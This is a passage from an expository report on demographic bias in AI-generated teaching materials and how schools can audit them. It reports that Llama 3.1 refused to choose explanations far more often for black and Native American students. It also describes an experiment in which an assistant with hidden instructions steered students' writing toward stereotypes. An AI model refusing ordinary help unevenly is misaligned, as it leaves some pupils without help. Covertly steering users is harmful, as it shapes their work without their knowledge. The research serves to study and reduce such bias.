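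Three people also read 50 matched pairs of stories and judged which story in each pair put more emphasis on agency, warmth and other qualities. Their chance-corrected agreement on the well-covered qualities was between 0.76 and 0.80, which is enough for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. The word counts matched their judgments fairly well for communion, with a correlation of 0.67, but poorly for agency (0.25), family (0.12) and ability (0.04). The last three correlations could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that models use warmer language for daughters, but much weaker evidence that the characters in sons' stories do more.

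The counts also cover every character in a story. If models gave daughters more heroines and sons more heroes, some of the difference may come from how models describe female and male characters rather than from how they adapt stories to the listener. The study did not include a request for "my child," so it can't show whether "daughter" added warmth or "son" removed it.

### Easier explanations for some pupils

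An AI tutor can also vary the difficulty of its explanations. Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, tested nine models using more than 17,000 explanations. They told a model that it was teaching, for example, "a low-income student," and asked it either to choose among ready-made explanations at different levels or to write a new one. They repeated this for 27 characteristics in groups such as income, disability, religion and race. They measured the difficulty of the explanations the models wrote with readability formulas, which estimate a school grade from features such as word and sentence length.

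They then calculated two bias scores for each group of characteristics:

z = (average level for one characteristic − average for its group) / standard deviation

Mean Absolute Bias = the average size of z, ignoring plus and minus signs

Maximum Difference Bias = highest z − lowest z

Suppose a model's explanations average grade 9 for low-income students, grade 10 for middle-income students and grade 11 for high-income students. The standard deviation of these three averages is 0.82, so the z scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The Mean Absolute Bias is 0.82 and the Maximum Difference Bias is 2.45.

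On average, Weissburg and colleagues found the highest Mean Absolute Bias for income, the highest Maximum Difference Bias for income and disability, and the lowest scores on both measures for sex and race. Whether this ranking reflects the size of the gaps depends on which standard deviation they used. The published formula appears to use the standard deviation of the group's averages, as in the example. If so, averages of 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 would produce the same scores as 9, 10 and 11, because dividing by that standard deviation cancels the size of the gaps. If they instead used the standard deviation of individual explanations, the scores do reflect the size of the gaps.

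The direction of the bias also varied. When GPT-4o chose among ready-made news articles, it gave disabled students harder ones than it gave able-bodied students, the reverse of the usual stereotype, but it wrote easier explanations for disabled students. All three main models followed the stereotypes for disability, income and national origin when they wrote explanations.

Some of the texts are more revealing than the scores. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student with an example about trading apples for oranges, but mentioned international business to a high-income student. All the models often answered a Hispanic student in Spanish, although the request was in English. Llama 3.1 refused to choose an explanation in more than 90% of cases when the student was black or Native American, but in fewer than 20% for other students. The refusals may be meant to avoid bias, but they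 leave these students without an explanation.

The requests made such guesses more likely because they called for an explanation suited to the student's "experience and prior knowledge" but gave only a label like "low-income," so a model had nothing else to adapt to. A readability formula also doesn't measure whether a simpler explanation is worse. A rich student may learn more about exchange rates from a short, plain explanation than from a convoluted one.

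The main models in that study date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on four models in *Compounding Disadvantage*, but only GPT-OSS 20B was newer. They used fuller profiles of students in India and the United States, including caste, race, income, disability and type of college. Income made a significant difference in every model and both countries, with effects of 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations. This supports the earlier finding about income without relying on the two bias scores.

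The largest reported gap, between the most privileged and most marginalized profiles, was 2.55 grade levels. Part of it may be defensible, since a student's college can roughly indicate how prepared they are. Gaps between students at the same type of college are more troubling. At the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's most prestigious engineering colleges, students with low incomes or from oppressed castes got explanations about 0.9 grade levels below those for privileged classmates.

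*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) examined whole tutoring conversations. Five AI tutors, including GPT-5-mini, taught mathematics, physics and chemistry to a pupil played by another language model. The researchers told the tutor about the pupil's sex, immigration background, first language or family income, but kept the simulated pupil's own instructions the same. A separate model judged, among other things, whether the tutor spotted mistakes, gave away answers too soon and suggested a next step the pupil could take.

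In this study, a pupil's first language and immigration background made more difference than sex or income. This need not contradict the other two studies, because the quality of tutoring and the difficulty of wording are different things. More capable tutors were not fairer, and the smallest model was the most consistent. Extra training in teaching shifted one model's biases but did not remove them. The exact number of biases is uncertain because the researchers flagged any gap whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, a rule that would flag about one comparison in 20 even if the tutors treated all pupils alike.

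Unlike a bedtime story, a tutoring conversation is influenced by the pupil's replies, so a gap could come from either the tutor or the pupil. To separate the two influences, the researchers ran one version of the test in which the simulated pupil stated one sex and the tutor's instructions gave another.

### Lesson plans for a "struggling school"

Describing a school to an AI can change the materials it writes for a whole class. For *ChatGPT's Pedagogical Approach and the Potential for Hidden Curriculum*, Rubel and Goidel (2026) asked ChatGPT-4 in December 2024 for five-lesson units on probability for eighth-graders working at grade level. One request didn't describe the school. A second described a "successful school" with high test scores whose graduates all go on to four-year colleges, and a third described a "struggling school" with low scores where most graduates don't. They ran each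 request three times, collected 45 lesson plans, and sorted the verbs in the instructions to the teacher.

| What the teacher does | No description | "Successful" school | "Struggling" school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows or explains | 58% | 47% | 43% |
| Leads discussion or draws out ideas | 34% | 29% | 28% |
| Monitors, supports or assesses | 5% | 18% | 18% |
| Manages the classroom | 3% | 6% | 4% |
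| Attends to feelings and motivation | 0% | 1% | 8% |

Two of the three units for the successful school included advanced topics, such as formal set notation, that appeared in none of the other six units. Only the successful school's pupils presented their findings to the class. The struggling school's teachers got most of the instructions to encourage pupils and celebrate their progress. Rubel and Goidel compare these differences to 1980 research that found American schools in working-class areas stressed following directions, while schools in affluent areas encouraged independent thinking.

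Their table supports only part of that comparison. Monitoring made up the same share of the verbs for both schools, and the struggling school's teachers did slightly less explaining relative to discussion. The difference in mathematical content matters more to pupils, but it is based on very few units. If two of the nine units had advanced topics for reasons unrelated to the school, both would fall in the successful group by chance about 8% of the time.

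The description of the struggling school also included low test scores, which a human teacher would take into account. Rubel and Goidel add that ChatGPT may have responded to the gloomy tone of the word "struggling" rather than to assumptions about who attends such schools. The study is weak evidence for a general claim about AI lesson plans, but it is a good reason to run a larger test with newer models.

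### Behavior plans

Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for children, tested four AI assistants for teachers and rated them a "moderate risk" overall. It warned that behavior plans written by such tools could show bias based on a student's perceived background, and advised schools not to use AI to write them.

Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* describes a test in which researchers asked Google's Gemini and a tool called MagicSchool for behavior plans for a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same request 50 times with names typical of white students and 50 times with names typical of black students. Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" for Annie and "immediate" responses for Lakeesha. Its plan for Kareem did not mention positive reinforcement.

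Prothero (2025), in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*, reports that Robbie Torney, who directs the nonprofit's AI programs, thought the individual plans for black students looked "pretty good." He noticed the differences only when he compared all of them with all the plans for white students, which a teacher who requests one plan can't do.

Google and MagicSchool said they could not reproduce the results, but Google turned off a shortcut in Google Classroom for generating behavior strategies while it did more testing. MagicSchool said it already told users not to enter students' names and was working with Common Sense Media to detect bias better.

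It is hard to judge who is right, because the nonprofit's announcement and the news reports give examples but not the share of plans in each group that recommended something punitive. With 50 plans per group, a difference of 15 punitive plans to 10 could easily be luck, while 25 to 10 almost certainly would not be. The companies also don't explain, in their quoted statements, how they tried to reproduce the results. Turning off the shortcut was still sensible, because a biased plan would harm a real child.

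### From the AI assistant to students' own writing

Pupils also write with AI, and may carry its bias into their own work. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 123 undergraduates. Each student read a short biography and wrote a career plan for the person in it. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the person's name and pronouns. Some students worked without AI, some used a model with neutral instructions, and others used the same model with hidden instructions to steer men and women toward stereotyped jobs.

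The researchers used a program to find "agentic" sentences, meaning those about pursuing goals, independence or achievement. They also checked whether more than 60% of American workers in each recommended occupation were of the person's own sex.

| Help with writing | Agentic sentences, plans for men | Agentic sentences, plans for women | Gap in percentage points | Plans with a stereotyped job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
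| No AI | 75% | 63% | 12 | 45% |
| Neutral AI | 68% | 64% | 3 | 39% |
| Biased AI | 72% | 48% | 24 | 71% |

With the biased assistant, students' plans for women became less agentic and recommended jobs dominated by women far more often, while their plans for men changed little. None of the 42 students who used it reported noticing anything unusual. Each of them wrote about only one person, so they had no matching plan to compare with their own.

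Random assignment makes this good evidence that a biased assistant can affect what students write. But the researchers created the bias deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how much bias ordinary assistants pass on. It also measured essays rather than beliefs. The researchers suggest that students may unknowingly "internalize" stereotypes, but some may have accepted the assistant's wording just to finish the task.

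The neutral assistant may have reduced stereotyping, but students who used it and students who worked alone did not differ significantly in their use of stereotyped jobs or in how agentic their plans for women were. The gap in agentic sentences between plans for men and plans for women narrowed mostly because the plans for men became less agentic.

### When adapting helps and when it narrows

Pupils should not all get identical materials, because a blind pupil needs a description of a diagram and a pupil who is new to English may need shorter sentences. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* says AI tools can help teachers adapt their existing materials, and recommends telling the tools about pupils' learning needs. Describing a pupil's identity is a poor substitute for describing those needs. A tutor cannot work out from "low-income" whether a pupil understands fractions, but can from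 a note that the pupil "can add fractions only when the denominators match".

Even an accurate description can lead to materials that hold a pupil back. Torney gives the example of tools that simplify texts for struggling readers. Easier texts can help, but a pupil who reads nothing else all year gets no practice with texts at grade level. Changing the help a pupil gets is therefore safer than changing the goal. The extra encouragement in the lesson plans for the struggling school could help pupils, provided the teacher also kept the advanced topics.

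Interests and culture are harder to judge. Muthukumarana and colleagues propose that when nobody has stated a child's interests, changing the child's sex should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities or roles in the stories. Under this rule, a girl who loves horses can get a story about horses, but she should not get fewer adventures because someone typed "daughter." Their word counts do not show that models break this rule, since a story can use warmer language without limiting what its heroine does.

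Using what a teacher knows about a pupil's background may also have benefits. In the large experiment with biology assignments, students were most engaged by interviews with scientists whose underrepresented identity they shared. Weissburg and colleagues accept that a relatable teacher can help, but say that researchers have not yet established where relatability ends and stereotyping begins. One of their examples is a GPT-4o response to a Christian student that described plumbing as a way to look after God's resources. Families might differ on whether they liked such a response. Letting pupils or parents ask for this kind of material avoids having to guess who would welcome it.

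Personalized stories also remove the incidental exposure to unfamiliar characters that children get from shared books. A boy whose class reads about a girl explorer learns about her even if he would not have chosen the book. If his stories are written for him alone, he may never read about a girl like her, and his sister may never hear the stories written for him. Boys could lose out too, because words about sociability were 14% less common in the stories for sons, and earlier reformers had already found it harder to get gentle boys into schoolbooks than brave girls.

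## How to audit AI-generated teaching materials

A school that wants to check its AI-generated materials can keep much of the textbook auditors' method, including stated categories, coders who work separately and a baseline chosen in advance. It has to change how it selects material, because a worksheet generator, unlike a textbook, has no fixed set of pages to review. Auditors must decide which requests to send, how many times to send each one, and when to start again because the model has changed.

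### What to collect

Textbook auditors looked for the books that most pupils used. Today's equivalent is what pupils see from the product their school has bought, which can differ from the underlying model's output. Vendors add hidden instructions, and in the career-plan experiment by Hossain and colleagues, such instructions were enough to push students' writing toward stereotypes. Auditors should therefore use the same screen as the teacher, leave the settings unchanged and keep any pictures. These outputs show what the tool offers, but teachers discard and edit drafts, so the school has to collect the finished worksheets to learn what reaches pupils.

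An audit should also count refusals. Muthukumarana and colleagues dropped 4,327 of their 67,200 planned bedtime stories because of refusals, missing text and similar faults. Excluding these stories makes sense when counting words, but a tool that refuses more often for one group of pupils serves that group worse.

Auditors should test AI tools with requests that teachers actually make. One teacher quoted in *Practitioner Voices Summit* (2026), a study of how teachers judge AI tools, began with "Design a lesson on linear functions for eighth grade algebra." Few bias researchers have tested requests like this. According to *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025), teachers' conversations with AI are largely about teaching methods, such as hands-on projects and tasks for mixed-ability classes. *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (2026) adds that some teachers ask for activities about careers, where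 stereotypes about jobs could do the most damage. Auditors can sample requests about careers more heavily and report those results separately.

A school can sort its own log of requests before drawing the sample, but it should remove pupils' names first. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026) offers a ready-made scheme that records the subject, the task and details such as grade level, pupils' backgrounds and special educational needs.

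### Short tests and realistic ones

AI companies already publish results from standard bias tests, which are much cheaper than collecting worksheets. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) checked whether such a test predicts what a model does in longer writing. For 40 occupations, half mostly female and half mostly male, they gave models the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is," and compared the probabilities that the next word would be male or female. They then asked for three longer texts about people in the same jobs: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a profile of an imaginary user of an AI product, and a short exercise for learners of English.

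They scored every test in three ways:

- skew: the average of the male share minus the female share, across all jobs
- neutrality: the average size of that gap, ignoring its direction
- stereotype: the average of the share that fits the job's majority sex minus the share that goes against it

A vendor could truthfully advertise a score of zero for a biased model by choosing which score to report. Suppose one model portrays 90% of nurses as women and 90% of builders as men. Its skew is 0, but its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.8. (Despite the name, a high neutrality score means that the model is not neutral.) If another model portrays 90% of nurses and 90% of builders as men, its skew is 0.8, but its stereotype score is 0.

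Across the three scores and three kinds of text, the rank correlation between the short test and the realistic one averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. A buyer who used the short test to pick the least biased of seven models would have picked the wrong one in all nine comparisons. The realistic tests did not predict each other either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, so a model that shows little bias in bedtime stories may still be biased in language exercises.

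The comparison with the short test covers only seven models from two families, because the makers of two others did not reveal the probabilities it needs. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. All seven are also old now. The result is better read as a lack of evidence that short tests work than as proof that they fail, but that is enough reason not to rely on them. Lum and colleagues say that teachers who care about the balance of men and women in their examples need to test a model on the task they plan to use it for.

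### How many prompts, and how many outputs

Suppose a school sends 20 prompts 20 times each and finds that about half of the main characters in the 400 outputs are girls. If the outputs were independent, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

But outputs from one prompt tend to resemble each other. A prompt about nursing may produce mostly women every time, so its twentieth output adds little to what the first few showed. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, written ρ, and reduce the sample size accordingly:

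effective sample = total outputs / (1 + (outputs per prompt − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, the 400 outputs carry about as much information as 400 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 400 / 2.9, or about 138, independent ones, and the margin grows to 8.3 points. An auditor who found 43% girls and used the smaller margin would report that girls are underrepresented, but with the correct margin the result is compatible with equal shares.

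More prompts help much more than more outputs from the same prompts:

| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Total outputs | Effective sample | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 138 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 183 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 308 | 5.6 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 4.9 |

Even an unlimited number of outputs from 20 prompts would leave a margin of about 6.9 points. An auditor who sends each prompt only once can't estimate ρ or see what a particular request usually produces. A hundred prompts with four outputs each is a sensible compromise.

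A correlation of 0.1 is fairly mild. If half the prompts produced 95% women and the other half 5%, ρ would be 0.81, the 400 outputs would give about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the margin of error would be nearly 20 percentage points. Auditors should run a small pilot to estimate ρ before choosing how many prompts and outputs to use. This reduction in effective sample size applies when the prompts represent a wider set of requests teachers might make. A school that only uses the same 20 prompts can ignore it.

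Five characters in one story also do not count as five independent observations, because the model generated them together.

Detecting small differences requires very large samples. Muthukumarana and colleagues generated their whole set of stories five times, with up to 840 stories per model in each round. For GPT-4.1, words about initiative and achievement were slightly more common in stories for sons in some rounds and in stories for daughters in others, so a school that ran only one round could have reported either result.

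### Coding numbers and roles separately

Most of the categories used in earlier audits of textbooks and tests also work for AI-generated materials. Auditors can record who appears, who has a job, who solves the problem, who needs help and who gets hurt, then report the numbers of characters separately from their roles. AI stories need one more category, because a count of males and females would skip characters such as a bear called "it." Auditors should also write down their baseline before they see any results, so that they can't later choose one that makes the tool look better or worse.

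One person could code 400 short stories in about 33 hours at five minutes each. A second coder doubles the hours of work, and each new subject or grade needs its own sample, so many auditors will want a language model to do most of the coding.

Models are very good at sorting easy text into categories. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, had 59 models sort 1,000 invented social media posts about research into categories such as praise, criticism and sarcasm. The best cheap models matched the reference labels 97% to 99% of the time and could code 50,000 posts for a few dollars. But Haman took the reference labels from three leading models and kept only posts on which all three agreed, so the test left out most of the hard cases.

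In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared human and LLM labels without assuming that any were correct. The three researchers, all doctoral students, and 13 models followed the same instructions to label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

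| | People with one another | Models with people, except the oldest model |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models did about as well as these coders, but that is a low standard. The coders had no training or practice, because the researchers wanted people and models to have exactly the same information, and an agreement of 0.28 is too low for any textbook audit.

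When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one study's rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with those people. The models tended to disagree on the same texts as the people did. Auditors can therefore have several models code everything, and give people the outputs on which the models disagree.

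Children's stories may be harder to code than political texts. Muthukumarana and colleagues had three human readers and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judge the same 50 pairs of bedtime stories. The readers agreed well with one another, but the model's chance-corrected agreement with their typical judgment was only 0.18 to 0.36 on the four qualities with enough examples. The sample is small, but the study is the closest evidence to what a school would need, and its model is newer than any that Nakamura and colleagues tested.

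### When the coder is biased too

A model that codes stories for stereotypes may rely on stereotypes itself. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) changed only the names in 211 descriptions of people and asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about them. On average, the models were 6 percentage points less likely to call a person self-disciplined if the name was typical of black Americans than if it was typical of white Americans. Most of the other differences between names were smaller, and many were not significant for individual models, but they were often in the same direction for nearly all 19.

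Dialect had a far greater effect. When Törnberg rewrote the same content in African American Vernacular English, the models were 77 percentage points less likely to rate it as professional and 69 points less likely to rate the speaker as educated. An auditor who used these models to check whether AI-written stories portray black characters as less competent could measure the models' bias instead of the stories'.

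Comparing the model with human coders on a small sample would probably not reveal a gap of 6 percentage points, because with 100 stories per group, the margin of error for each group's share is about 10 points. A better safeguard is to replace names and pronouns with labels such as "Child A" before the model classifies what each character does. Auditors can then count characters by sex and ethnic group separately, using the original text. Labels don't remove dialect, which runs through the whole passage, so auditors can write the same passage in both dialects and check whether the model's classifications change.

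Auditors can also correct the model's counts with a random sample that people have coded:

corrected share = model's share in all outputs + (people's share − model's share in the checked sample)

Suppose the model labels the heroine passive in 40% of all the stories about girls. In a random sample of 100 of these stories, the model labels 42 heroines passive, while human readers label 34 passive. The corrected figure is 40 + (34 − 42) = 32%. Auditors need separate checks for stories about boys and for each school subject, since the model may make different mistakes in each. Bin Shiha (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Bias Detection in Higher Education Online Content*, trained a model to detect bias in university texts and found that it improved on humanities materials but transferred poorly to science and technology lectures.

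Without such checks, an audit can easily reach the wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from published research with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often because a real difference was missed than because a false one was found. The false alarm rate was about 10% when researchers used 100 human labels alone, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. However, an audit with so few labels will miss many real but modest differences.

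Baumann and colleagues also showed that a researcher who wanted to cheat could have found a "significant" difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed, just by choosing among the models they tested and a few wordings of the instructions. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a vendor that audits its own product can still choose the model and wording that give the result it wants. It should publish its coding instructions before the audit and report every version it tried.

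### A score for tutor-training lessons

Peng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework*, propose a more automatic method, which they applied to AI-written lessons for training tutors. GPT-4o first lists the words a lesson uses for each group and the qualities it attaches to them. A program then calculates how closely the words for each group are associated with each set of qualities. It uses word embeddings that change with the sentence, so that "discipline" gets different numbers in "self-discipline" and in "a scientific discipline." For two groups, the basic score is:

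effect size = (average association for group 1 − average association for group 2) / standard deviation of all the associations

The method repeats this in many contexts and averages the results, with more weight on the more precise ones. To test it, Peng and colleagues had three trained people compile word lists for the same lessons, and calculated the scores again:

| Lesson | Score from people's word lists | Score from GPT-4o's word lists |
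|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.127 | −0.101 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.230 | 0.241 |
| 4 | −0.166 | −0.172 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.993, which is evidence that GPT-4o can replace the people who compile the lists. Peng and colleagues also describe it as evidence of a reliable assessment of bias, but both columns come from the same formula applied to the same lessons, so they would agree even if the formula measured something unimportant. To validate the score, researchers would have to compare it with careful readers' judgments of how biased each lesson is. To connect it with harm, they would have to give the lessons to trainee tutors and see whether the tutors' beliefs or treatment of pupils changed.

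Four lessons are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about 0.70 to almost 1. The two lists also produce some large differences in scores that the correlation doesn't show. For example, the second lesson scores more than twice as high with one list as with the other.

The word lists may be more useful than the score. In one lesson about successful students from different countries, the people's lists link the American student to independence, creativity and leadership, and the Chinese student to precision and discipline. An editor can see the stereotype in those lists and work out which sentences to change, which isn't possible from a score of 0.23 alone. When a lesson covers several groups, the method also averages the scores for each pair, so associations in opposite directions could cancel out.

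### Matched prompts, pupils' answers and new versions

The steps so far measure what a whole class might receive. To find out whether a tool treats pupils differently, auditors send matched prompts, which also reduces sampling error. If a prompt about a space voyage produces adventurous stories for girls and boys alike, subtracting one group's result from the other's removes that effect. With the earlier figures of 20 prompts, 20 outputs for each version and ρ = 0.1, the margin of error for the difference between girls and boys is about 6.6 points if each prompt affects both versions equally. It would be about 11.8 points if the auditor used one set of 20 prompts for girls and another for boys.

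Matched tests make it easy to run too many comparisons. Törnberg tested 2,964 differences. If no model had responded to the names, about 148 of them would still have looked significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so he applied a stricter standard. A school that compares ten groups of pupils on 20 measures needs to do the same, or decide in advance which few comparisons matter most.

Auditors can also check AI-written questions for DIF if enough pupils answer each one. A tutor that writes a new question for every pupil never collects enough answers for this, but the vendor could instead build questions from fixed templates, as the researchers in Luxembourg did, and pool the answers to each template. This can show that a template is unfair, but not that a particular wording is. For important tests, it is safer to save the generated questions, try them out and reuse them like any other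 test questions.

A textbook audit stays valid while pupils use the same edition, but an AI company may replace a model during the school year. Haman notes that companies routinely update or withdraw models, so auditors should record the version, date, prompts and settings, and keep the outputs. They should then send the same prompts to each new version, which makes the comparison more precise for the same reason that matched prompts do. They should also add a few new, secret prompts each time, because a vendor that knows the whole list could adjust its product to pass.

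### Who answers for a worksheet

A state can hold the publisher of a printed textbook responsible. With an AI worksheet, one company trains the model, another builds the classroom tool, a district buys the tool, and a teacher types the request and hands out the result. The teacher is often the only one of them who sees the worksheet, but has the least power to change how the tool works.

California's social content standards seem to cover AI-generated worksheets, since the California Department of Education states that instructional materials used in the state's public schools must comply with them. But the state's review starts when a publisher submits a finished product, and nobody submits a page that a teacher made just before class. A vendor could submit samples, but their approval wouldn't show whether next week's pages comply. Assembly Bill 715 also applies some of the state's rules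 to classroom instruction, so a teacher might be held responsible for a worksheet that no reviewer saw.

Washington State's system is easier to adapt because a district there could change its own review form to require that vendors supply an audit based on repeated prompts.

Vendors tend to leave the problem to teachers. MagicSchool's advice not to enter pupils' names is good for privacy and should also prevent differences based on names, but it doesn't prevent differences caused by a teacher typing "low-income" or "struggling school."

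International guidance is mostly voluntary. In its 2023 guidance on generative AI, UNESCO advises schools and universities to validate tools before using them, but it cannot enforce this. In its *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which are for teachers, the European Commission insists on a "human-centred" approach. These guidelines cover lesson planning and generative AI but are not binding, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

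The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it concentrates on decisions about pupils rather than on the stories they read. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the relevant annex, which treats an AI system as "high-risk" if its purpose is:

- to decide who gets into a school or course
- to evaluate what pupils have learned, including when the results steer their learning
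- to assess what level of education a person should receive
- to detect cheating in tests

A tool that only writes worksheets is not on this list, but an AI tutor that marks a pupil's answers and uses the marks to choose the next exercise probably is. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. Regulators can also infer a product's intended use from its advertising, so a vendor that promotes a worksheet generator as a way to assess each child and set the right level may bring it under the stricter rules.

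Companies that sell high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, allow for human oversight and monitor the systems after release. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. Until then, schools will have to rely on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to work out which products the duties will cover. The amendment also gives companies more room to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. This could help them calculate DIF, which requires knowing which group each pupil belongs to.

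### Checking pages, approving tools or sampling

Schools could check every output, approve the tool before they buy it, or sample its outputs after release. A district where 1,000 teachers each make five one-page worksheets a week for 36 weeks would produce 180,000 pages a year. At the 75 cents a page that California charges for its social content review, an outside check of every page would cost $135,000 a year. If teachers checked the pages themselves, at two minutes each, they would need 6,000 hours.

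Teachers should be reading the pages for mistakes anyway, and they can readily notice an ugly caricature or a physics problem in which a migrant worker gets an electric shock. But they can't see a pattern across hundreds of worksheets, such as a shortage of women doctors. They also can't check a pupil's conversation with an AI tutor before it happens, though some products let them read it afterward.

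Auditing a tool before approving it can catch patterns of bias before any pupil sees them, and it gives the buyer leverage. An audit of ten kinds of material would take about 170 hours of human work if two people each coded 100 outputs per kind and a model coded the rest. The district would have to repeat the audit whenever the model changed. A state or a group of districts could share the work.

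Small vendors would object that only large companies can afford repeated audits. Diane Ravitch's complaint about frightened editors also applies, because a vendor could pass most easily by telling its model to avoid difficult subjects or leave out people altogether. An approval audit should therefore check for missing content as well as offensive content. For example, it could ask for a lesson on slavery or a story about a religious holiday, and fail the tool if either result was bland.

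Sampling after release uses the requests teachers actually make. Because nearly every output comes from a different request, a sample of 400 will have a margin of error closer to 4.9 points than to 8.3, although similar requests from the same teacher could widen it. Having two people code 100 outputs by hand each month would take about 200 hours a year, and would also catch model changes the vendor had not announced.

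The main objections are that some pupils will already have seen the biased material, and that the district has to store what teachers and pupils type. Teachers may also suspect that the real purpose is to monitor them. A district can reduce the last two problems by removing names, pooling outputs from many schools and deleting the records after coding. Pupils' private conversations with an AI tutor need stronger protection than worksheets do.

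These methods catch different faults, so a district that can afford both should audit a tool before approving it and then sample its output, while teachers continue to read what they hand out. Districts with less money would do better to start with sampling, because an approval audit goes out of date when the model changes. In either case, the contract should require the vendor to report model changes, allow outside audits and fix any faults found. It should also let the district leave if the vendor does not comply.
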